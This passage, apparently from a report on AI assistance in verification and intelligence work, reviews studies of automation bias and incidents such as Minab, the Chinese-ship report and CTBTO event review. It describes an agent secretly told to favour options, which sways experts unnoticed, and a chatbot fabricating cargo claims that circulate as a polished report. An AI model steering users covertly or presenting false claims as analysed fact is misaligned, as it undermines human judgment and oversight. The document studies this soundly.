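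The adviser's description influenced the cadets more than the public. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and doesn't explain the difference.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The result shows that cadets believe what they read about a system's testing, which helps an organisation only if the claims are true.

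#### People or responses?

The main comparison in the West Point paper has an N of 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets. These Ns count responses and are more than twice the number of people in each group. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of responses with AI advice is about 1,560 for the public and 524 for the cadets. A simple test on these numbers treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. The adjusted model corrects for this, and the difference in following wrong advice remains statistically significant, but this result is based on only 20 responses in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

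A more serious doubt about algorithm aversion concerns the number of responses counted. Kahn and colleagues report that 45.1% of the public's responses and 44.4% of the cadets' rejected correct advice, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They say the analysis covers only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. That should have left about half of the rounds, but the reported numbers of responses match nearly all of them.

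If the Ns include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the responses counted as rejections were not rejections. About 258 of the cadets' responses would then have come after correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should usually have matched their first answer. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet and the AI probably both had the right answer and the cadet kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 45% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often people reject good advice.

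### Professionals who discount good advice

Forecasting provides better evidence that professionals can underrate algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice, which captures partial trust that a yes-or-no record of switching would miss. If someone first puts the chance of an event at 20%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 30%, they have moved a quarter of the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is zero if they ignore the advice and one if they adopt it entirely.

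Lay people in these experiments gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so the problem may have been confidence in their own judgment more than a dislike of machines.

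Doctors can behave similarly. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their average performance, and they often overrode it even when its predictions were confident.

Both the cadets and the forecasters stayed closer to their first answers than lay people did. This helped the cadets, who received worthless advice, and hurt the forecasters, who received good advice. Neither result shows that professionals can tell good advice from bad. The few nuclear experts in the cooling-tower search came closer to showing this, since correct outputs helped them and wrong ones did no measurable harm.

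Whether expertise protects people or makes them stubborn depends partly on the quality of the advice. An experienced inspector may resist a bad ranking because she knows the sites, or because she resists every ranking. Distinguishing the two requires counting the good rankings she rejected as well as the bad ones.

Professionals sometimes accept good advice. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the AI agent improved their verdict accuracy by 77% compared with a control group, and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute of work. Microsoft was testing its own product, and some of the speed gain came from how the agent ordered the emails. An office that measured only how often these analysts agreed with the software could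 have mistaken the improvement for automation bias.

### Judgment calls without a right answer

The aircraft task always had a correct identification. Much of an analyst's work is less clear-cut, because she must also decide what to measure, what to compare and how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The company's researchers tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

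Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, to evaluate an advice programme for farms. The fictional cooperative that ran the programme wanted to know whether to extend it to all its members or end it. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on made-up data. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then a recommendation, each with two defensible options. According to Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, the choices included whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and whether to compare farms' adjusted levels of output or changes over time between farms with and without the programme.

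For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from participants told the agent to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival.

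The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned preference at that step shifted the result by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that influence over the early steps can carry through to a decision that a person makes freely at the end. In verification, an agent might suggest which months of imagery to compare or what counts as a significant change. Those suggestions would shape the list of sites an inspector chooses from, even if the inspector had full authority over the final choice.

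#### Why participants went along

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

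When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% changed sides, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them. The other 40% kept their position, whereas participants went against the agent's preference in only 14% of all decisions. The trial did not assign people to commit early, and those who did may have had stronger opinions, so this difference does not show that writing down one's view first, as KIberblick recommends, protects it from the agent's influence.

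Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but few recognised the agent's part in them. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A written justification in the analyst's own name is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, because its main argument may have come from the software without the analyst saying so.

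#### Deference without error

Both options were defensible every time, so the 86% is not an error rate, and the trial cannot show whether these professionals would have followed good advice more often than bad. Some may have found the agent's argument convincing, which is a good reason to choose between two reasonable methods. Others may have gone along because the choice seemed unimportant. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the usual measures of over-reliance require a known right answer, and they leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

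The agent also made the analyses better and faster. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned such agents to preserve independent judgment would get worse analyses.

The danger is greater when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that, in a check without assigned preferences, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Several teams could then reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation, although it came from one model's tendencies. This is a particular concern for states that review each other's compliance, because two governments might send separate teams to study the same images and still not get two independent opinions.

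The trial has several limits. Its agent was told to argue for one side, which could make it more persuasive than an ordinary assistant that sets out both. The trial used only one task, and participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years of professional experience or less. Anthropic's researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though with 50 people the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. An inspector who has visited a plant for ten years might be harder to sway than an analyst who was introduced to the subject an hour earlier.

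### Training analysts to recognise AI-made images

Analysts can distrust the evidence as well as the software that sorts it. An office worried about fabricated images may start to reject real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested whether brief training could help 32 US government intelligence analysts.

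The analysts judged 40 images of people, about half real and half AI-generated, with no time limit. An expert then spent 30 minutes showing them typical signs of AI generation, such as deformed hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that could not work. Afterwards they judged another 40 images. Half the analysts saw one set before the training and the other after it, while the rest saw the sets in the opposite order.

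Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. They report a 14.2-point improvement on real images, to which they attribute most of the gain, and no significant improvement on AI-generated ones. That would mean the analysts improved mainly by rejecting fewer real photographs. However, the paper's regression results support a smaller gain, mostly on the AI-generated images. The table shows the accuracy those results imply for each set.

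| | Set A, before → after | Set B, before → after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | about 5.5 points |
| Real images | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | about 3 points |
| AI-generated images | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | about 8 points |

The reported 9-point effect is the difference between the two groups' gains. Analysts who started with set B and then saw set A improved from 68% to 78%, a gain of 10 points. Those who started with set A and then saw set B improved from 72% to 73%, a gain of one. Both groups had the training, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels its effect. The 9 points mostly reflect the difference in difficulty between the sets, since one group moved to easier images and the other to harder ones. Averaging the two gains cancels that difference and leaves the effect of training, about 5.5 points.

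A separate analysis in the paper is consistent with the smaller gain. Kamali and colleagues used signal detection theory, as Setter and colleagues did for the radar analysts, and found that training significantly improved the ability to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Training also made the analysts slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, though that shift was not statistically significant. If they had improved mainly by accepting more real photographs, they should have become less inclined to call images AI-generated.

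The training still seems worthwhile. Kamali and colleagues note that earlier courses often helped people catch fakes but also made them doubt genuine pictures. In one of these courses, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on AI-made faces and fell by 5 points on real ones. The intelligence analysts got better at catching fakes without becoming less accurate on real images, so they had not just become more suspicious of every image. The expert had included a few real photographs with blur and compression marks to teach the analysts that a visible flaw does not prove an image is fake.

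Experience gave a limited advantage. Analysts with no background in digital forensics started at about 63% and gained 9 points, while those with more than a year of it started at 74% and gained 2. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference in gains may be due to chance. The test also came straight after the lesson and used photographs of people, many of which can be checked for a malformed hand or a strange reflection. A faked satellite image of a warehouse roof might have no flaws that are so easy to recognise, and image generators may stop making the mistakes the analysts learned to look for.

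## Three military cases: the 1983 missile alarm, the Minab strike and the Chinese cargo ship

In most of those experiments, people worked alone on tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. In a real organisation, many people handle a machine's output before anyone acts on it, and they may learn late, or never, whether it was right. In the three military incidents below, one from 1983 and two from 2026, a computer or database indicated a threat or target that was not there. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, and they include no false negatives because those seldom make the news.

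### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American bases. The computers signalled one launch, then four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, but he couldn't launch anything himself. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so the Soviet leadership would have had only minutes to respond.

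Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But by Petrov's account, he telephoned them and reported a false alarm before he could prove it was one.

Petrov explained why he judged the alarm false in later interviews, including one with The Washington Post in 1999 and one with the BBC in 2013. His main reason was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and believed it had gone into service too early. Operators who watched the satellite pictures told him they saw no missiles, though the rules required him to go by the computer. Soviet ground radars showed nothing either. Finally, he had a gut feeling that the alarm was wrong.

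These reasons varied in strength. The radars could not detect missiles below the horizon and would have picked up real ones only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. The pictures also came from satellites, so they were only partly independent of the alarm. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence, but it rested on the assumption that an American attack would be large. A small strike on Soviet command posts, which Soviet leaders feared at the time, might also have begun with a handful of missiles.

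After about twenty minutes, no missile had landed. Investigators eventually found that the satellite's sensor had mistaken sunlight, reflected at a certain angle off high clouds, for missile exhaust.

#### Evidence and luck

A rough calculation with invented inputs suggests that the evidence supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Suppose the satellites raised one false alarm a year, and the chance of an American attack in any year was 1 in 100. Before anyone looked at the details, the odds that an alarm was false would be 100 to 1. If half of all false alarms showed only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 20 did, a report of five missiles would raise those odds to 1,000 to 1. With a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 10, they would still be 100 to 1. Petrov had no long record of false alarms to consult, and he told the BBC that he put the odds at 50–50.

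Petrov was lucky that the 1983 false alarm looked implausible, because his main argument for dismissing it depended on that. The argument would have been useless in November 1979, when a training scenario in American warning computers produced the picture of a full-scale Soviet attack. American officers dismissed that alarm after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles, a method that works whatever a false alarm looks like.

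It was also luck that Petrov was on shift. He was an engineer by training, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He thought another officer would probably have passed the warning on as real. That might not have led to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no country would have launched on data from one system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. Even so, a warning reported as real would have put the leadership under great pressure before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

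One correct override cannot show that Petrov could tell real alarms from false ones. An officer who distrusted every alarm would have made the same decision that night, and also in a real attack. Petrov is often the model for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. But his example mainly supports giving that person a second source of evidence and some knowledge of how the machine fails.

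Petrov's superiors gave him no reward and reprimanded him for gaps in his log. He answered that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), an Associated Press report, calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

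The Pentagon has kept its investigation secret. Much of what is known comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, often through outlets with strong views. Erfan's newsletter openly opposes the Trump administration, and *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, summarizes a Bloomberg article.

According to Bloomberg's sources, as RT relays them, the US military had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In 2019, an American analyst noticed that it was a primary school and recorded the correction in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database that the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached the commanders. At least two databases in which imagery analysts recorded their remarks also lacked a link to the official database.

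If this account is right, an analyst had overridden the faulty label almost seven years before the strike, but the override had no effect. The analyst did not show automation bias, and neither did commanders who could not have seen the note. Anyone who had the time and duty to recheck the site but relied on the old label would be a better example.

#### What Maven does with an image

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence, maps and targeting tools on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically. Detection software draws a box around a possible vehicle or building in an image and suggests what it is. An analyst checks the detection against the image and other intelligence, then accepts or rejects it. Accepted detections can become proposed targets, which other staff match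 with weapons and send to a commander for approval.

Little has been published about the accuracy of Maven's detections. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% in snow. These percentages don't separate false positives from false negatives, and the software may have improved in the two years since. The DoD Inspector General (2026) lists a February 2026 joint evaluation of Maven's integration at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, but the evaluation is classified.

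Better detection would not have helped in Minab. Software could have outlined the building there perfectly while the record attached to it was wrong. An accuracy test on tanks measures whether the machine recognises what is in the picture, not whether the description of a site is up to date or whether a correction made in one database appears in another.

#### How much people reviewed

After the strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in a video statement that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reports. That may have been true in Minab, but a person could approve the target without knowing about the school, because the screen or the file contained only the old label. War on the Rocks distinguishes this kind of problem from automation bias, because people cannot misjudge options that the software never showed them.

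Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, in a barrage that Maven helped to coordinate. That is an average of one every 86 seconds over 24 hours, but this rate measures only how fast US forces struck. Staff may have prepared many of the targets months or years earlier. The country that starts a war also has some control over its timing, so there could have been time to check the targets again. If rechecking each target took two hours, 50 people could have rechecked all 1,000 in a 40-hour week.

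Keeping a list of schools and hospitals up to date is routine work, and the Pentagon may not have had enough people left to do it. Erfan reports that the investigators blamed staff cuts, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on AI, along with the flawed intelligence. Members of Congress, including Crow and Warren, complained in a letter that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost key staff and leadership, and that the Army had stopped funding civilian protection training and a data platform for the programme.

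#### What is disputed and what changed

President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. But a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had already found the US responsible for an unintentional strike, according to a New York Times report relayed by Newswav. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the attack calculated. The evidence of an old label supports the Pentagon's finding over Araghchi's account, but it comes from people close to the American investigation.

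Sources differ on AI's role in the strike. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's findings, mentions Maven alongside outdated data and satellite images. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data "fed into the system". It remains unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only displayed a target people had already chosen. Automation bias would be a good explanation if Maven proposed or prioritized the school, but a weak one if it only displayed the target.

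Palantir has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to the Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This could catch an old image or two records that disagree, but it could not have found the 2019 correction unless someone had first connected the database that held it. Staff may also check less if they know the software has already done so, as students in Skitka's simulator did when they had an automated aid.

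The investigation remains closed. RT reports that the inquiry ordered by Cooper finished in April, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that a separate review of the intelligence was delayed. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also wanted to know whether AI-enabled targeting had failed in other cases the government had not disclosed.

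### The Chinese cargo ship

The senators were also concerned about a near miss at sea, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces came close to boarding the ship because of the report.

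All of this depends on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's description of what each source knew. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The senators' letter adds political weight but no new evidence, since it cites the public reports.

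#### From a question to an intelligence report

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells the case most fully. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst accepted the answer, used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

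The chatbot introduced the false claim at the first step, but the second step made the error harder for others to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other" report. Officers who receive such a document reasonably assume that a trained person has read the sources, considered other explanations and decided how confident to be. That used to be a fair assumption because a competent-looking report took a competent person hours to write. AI can now produce the same headings and sober phrasing in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the analysis.

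Standards for intelligence reports exist partly to make that work visible. Under ICD 203, the American directive on analysis, analysts should separate their confidence in a judgment from the certainty of the underlying facts, according to slides from a National Academies workshop. Here, an analyst might have been certain that the manifest contained a particular entry but doubtful that the entry meant a nuclear component. Software that rewrites a chatbot's answer can state both levels of certainty even if nobody has assessed either. CNN's account doesn't include the text of the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it expressed any doubt.

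Combining sources in one answer makes the problem worse. If the chatbot takes the ship's name from an intercept and its route from a public tracking site, but describes its cargo without any source, the paragraph may attribute all three to "intelligence". A reader would have to trace each statement to its source to discover that the claim about the cargo has none.

The table sets out where someone could have stopped the error.

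| Step | Who could have caught it | What they needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst | The manifest data behind the answer |
| AI drafts the standard report | The analyst | The source of each statement in the draft |
| The report circulates | A reviewer, if there was one | The same records, without relying on the draft |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials directing the operation | The intelligence beneath the report |

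Officials caught the error only at the last check, shortly before the planned boarding. They looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage. Keating notes that CNN does not explain how they found the error. They may have looked because boarding a Chinese ship was such a serious step. If so, they might have missed a false report with milder consequences.

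One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. The report's lack of support was enough to settle whether to board, even if no one knew the actual cargo.

#### Whether the analyst showed automation bias

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. It looks like a commission error, but that label leaves much unexplained. Nobody has reported how long the analyst spent on the answer, what warnings the chatbot gave, or whether the analyst looked at the manifest again. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

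An analyst could plausibly accept such an answer. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the models' judgment even when they knew it was wrong. It also mentions a Princeton paper on chatbots that give users false confidence by agreeing with them too readily. An analyst who already suspected the ship could have asked a leading question and received a confident yes. After putting that answer in a report, the analyst might feel it was their own conclusion, much as the professionals in the farm-programme trial repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

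Organisational conditions also mattered. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere and warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept AI's conclusions unchecked. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first". Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May that some commanders were more careful, including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, where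 the analyst worked.

No office can promise that its standards will keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence reports, as the senators want, any more than it can promise reports without human errors. A more useful rule would require every factual statement to cite its original record and every inference to carry the name of the person who checked it. The cargo claim might have failed that test before the aircraft took off.

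### From a boarding to an inspection

The ship is the closest of the three cases to verification. Officials received a claim about hidden nuclear material, based on documents and intercepts, and had to decide whether to send people to look. An inspectorate makes much the same decision when it requests access to a site. Software could also easily misjudge trade records, because many parts of a nuclear programme have innocent uses. The same kind of vacuum pump can serve a uranium plant or a food factory, so a chatbot could read a manifest correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

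The most obvious difference is time. Petrov had minutes, while an inspectorate may monitor a building for months before asking to see it. But some deadlines in verification are short. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the treaty's executive council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive. The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA visit certain locations with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' when inspectors are already at the site. The IAEA can do its checks before giving notice, but the council's 12 hours begin when it receives the request. Waiting may also give the state time to remove evidence.

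More time does not guarantee better checking. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, the naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easy-to-read results gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. These pressures come from how the work is set up, not from anyone's intentions. Because they rarely cause an immediate error, the argument is hard to test, but it fits Minab, where the correction went missing years before the strike. An inspectorate with a year for each case could develop the same habits if its managers counted how many flags each analyst closed per week.

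Edmondson recommends that analysts explicitly choose a "posture". A verification office could apply this by recording at the start of a case whether it needs a quick provisional answer or a slower one, and which evidence someone must see before the office acts. The officials who stopped the boarding had to improvise that decision while aircraft were in the air.

Inspectors can also question the other side, which military planners usually cannot do. The US military could not realistically have asked the school in Minab whether it was a naval base, and questioning the Chinese ship's owner might have revealed the operation. A suspected state has reasons to lie, but even a dishonest answer gives inspectors something to check. The state can also point out a plain mistake, such as a misread manifest, before anyone travels.

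An international inspection agency has to defend its requests for access before governments that distrust each other, so it has a strong reason to keep records it can show them. But governments also pass it intelligence, sometimes without the raw material. A member state could send a report whose central claim came from a chatbot, in a format that suggests weeks of work. The agency's analysts would be in the same position as the officers who read about the Chinese ship, except that they might have no right to see the underlying intelligence. They could ask the government how it used AI and give the report less weight if it refused to answer.

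The relative harm of false alarms and missed violations is also different in verification. In all three military cases, doubt seems wise because the alarm or label was false and acting on it could kill people. A mistaken inspection wastes money, damages goodwill and may embarrass a government, but inspectors can apologise and leave. A missed violation could allow a state to build a weapon. Petrov is therefore a poor model for an analyst already inclined to dismiss flags.

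The military cases give better guidance on how to question a flag. In 1979, American officers checked the sensors behind the alarm, and in 2026 officials checked the intelligence behind the report about the ship. The equivalent in Minab would have been to search every database for remarks about the site, including databases not linked to the official one. An inspectorate can do this before it requests access, and can assign the search to someone who hasn't yet read the finished report. That person needs the authority to delay the request and enough time to read the records.

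## Nuclear-test monitoring: analysts who correct an automatic list every day

Since 1999, analysts at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna have checked software-generated lists every day against the records behind them. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO monitors the world for them. Although 187 states have signed the treaty since 1996, it has not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation already runs the monitoring system provisionally. Its data centre keeps both the software's lists and the analysts' corrected versions, so researchers can count how often the two differ in real verification work.

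According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had passed certification by the end of 2025. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. The event lists come from these three networks, and a fourth network collects radioactive particles and gases.

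### Three automatic lists

Software first searches each station's recording for signals that rise above the usual background. It notes each signal's time and strength, estimates the direction it came from, and labels the type of wave. It then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. This is difficult because most signals belong to no event that anyone could identify. Gauthier (2009), in *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline*, found that a new signal arrived about every eight seconds in October 2002, and that the software used only 11% of them. Global Association, the program that has long matched signals from different stations, tries points on a grid covering the Earth and looks for signals whose times and directions fit an event at each point.

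Qorbani, Wang and colleagues describe the three resulting lists in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. The first appears after about an hour and uses data from the primary seismic stations and the hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations that might have detected the same events. The second list, after four hours, adds those recordings and the infrasound data, which arrive later because sound travels slowly through the atmosphere. The third, after six hours, adds any late data, and analysts start from that list.

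### Four steps of human review

*Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) describes the review in four steps. Analysts first go through the third list event by event, rejecting false events and correcting the rest by retiming signals, renaming them, and adding or removing stations. The second step is scanning, in which they look for events missing from the list. In the third, they review the location and signals of every event saved so far, and in the fourth they check the bulletin's quality and consistency.

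The last two steps cover only events that somebody has already saved. A reviewer can catch a false event or a bad location there, but she has no entry to check for an event that everyone missed. Finding events the software missed therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, though analysts may happen to notice some while correcting others.

This work produces two bulletins. The analysts' own bulletin, the Late Event Bulletin, includes events recorded by as few as three seismic stations, or two infrasound or two hydroacoustic stations. The official Reviewed Event Bulletin is stricter and requires at least three primary stations and enough measurements to reach a combined weight of about 4.6. A seismic arrival time counts as 1, so three arrival times alone are not enough.

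Analysts make many changes even to the events they keep. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted the changes to signals from one group of seismic stations in 2023. Analysts renamed 117,024 signals, about 33%, and moved the timing of 72,875, about 26%, by more than two seconds. These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be added together. Analysts also added 73,937 signals that the software had not detected. They can make these corrections because they have the recordings in front of them.

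### More than half of the automatic events fail

The fullest count of rejections is old, covering 1999 to 2009. Procopio, Young and Lewis, in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*, compared the third automatic list with the official bulletin for those years and found that analysts rejected 224,643 of 421,244 automatic events, or 53%. Gauthier's count for October 2002 was 55%.

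In Gauthier's data, about one in seven rejected events shared a signal with an event that analysts later built themselves. In these cases, the software had detected part of a real event but had grouped the signals incorrectly.

The comparison with the official bulletin also counts an event as rejected if an analyst kept it but it fell short of the official standard. This made little difference in 2002, when about 4% of the analysts' events fell short, but it matters now because the share for the last five years is about 26.5%, according to *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, 2025). The overall totals understate the rejection rate, because the analysts' bulletin includes many events that were never on the automatic list. Qorbani and colleagues count 1.27 million automatic events and 945,000 events in the analysts' bulletin between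 1999 and May 2023, a difference of about a quarter. If analysts added between 13% and 27% of the events in their bulletin, they rejected between 35% and 46% of the automatic events.

By any of these counts, the analysts do not simply approve the software's output. Their situation favours vigilance. About half the entries are wrong, so an analyst often has errors to correct, but enough are real that she cannot dismiss the list as noise. She also has to save or reject each event. An analyst with one real flag in 50, as in the earlier hypothetical, would have much more reason to stop looking.

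Attempts to automate the rejections show why people still do them. Gauthier wrote rules for spotting false events and reported that they worked perfectly on his 26 days of data. Procopio and colleagues trained a more sophisticated model on half of their ten-year archive and tested it on the other half. It was right 83% of the time and misjudged roughly one real event in six. They concluded that it wasn't good enough to use because it might remove an important event. An analyst who rejects half the list may also remove real events, but nobody has measured how often.

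### How many events people add

Wang and colleagues report that analysts added 167,966 events between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. These events made up 27% of the analysts' bulletin, or 36% by a second method of counting. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) found that scanning supplied about 17% of the official bulletin. The older studies reported even lower figures.

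| Study | Period | Added events as a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | October 2002 | Official bulletin | 12% |
| Procopio and colleagues | 1999–2009 | Official bulletin | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, by identification number | 2010–2022 | Analysts' bulletin | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues, by comparing events | 2010–2022 | Analysts' bulletin | 36% |
| Ali and Alamneh | 2025 study | Official bulletin | about 17% |

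The 27% and the 36% describe the same events but come from different ways of counting. Each event in the database keeps its identification number however much an analyst changes it. Counting by number therefore attributes an event to the software even if an analyst moved it a long way and replaced half its signals. The other method uses a program to estimate which events in the two lists are the same, and this program probably treats a heavily corrected event as a new one. The analysts' bulletin held about 622,000 events in this period, so the gap of nine percentage points is about 56,000 events. For those, the software may have supplied an entry that described the event poorly.

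Counting the events that analysts added can also overstate what the software missed. Of the 240 events added in October 2002, 71 reused signals from automatic events that the analysts had rejected.

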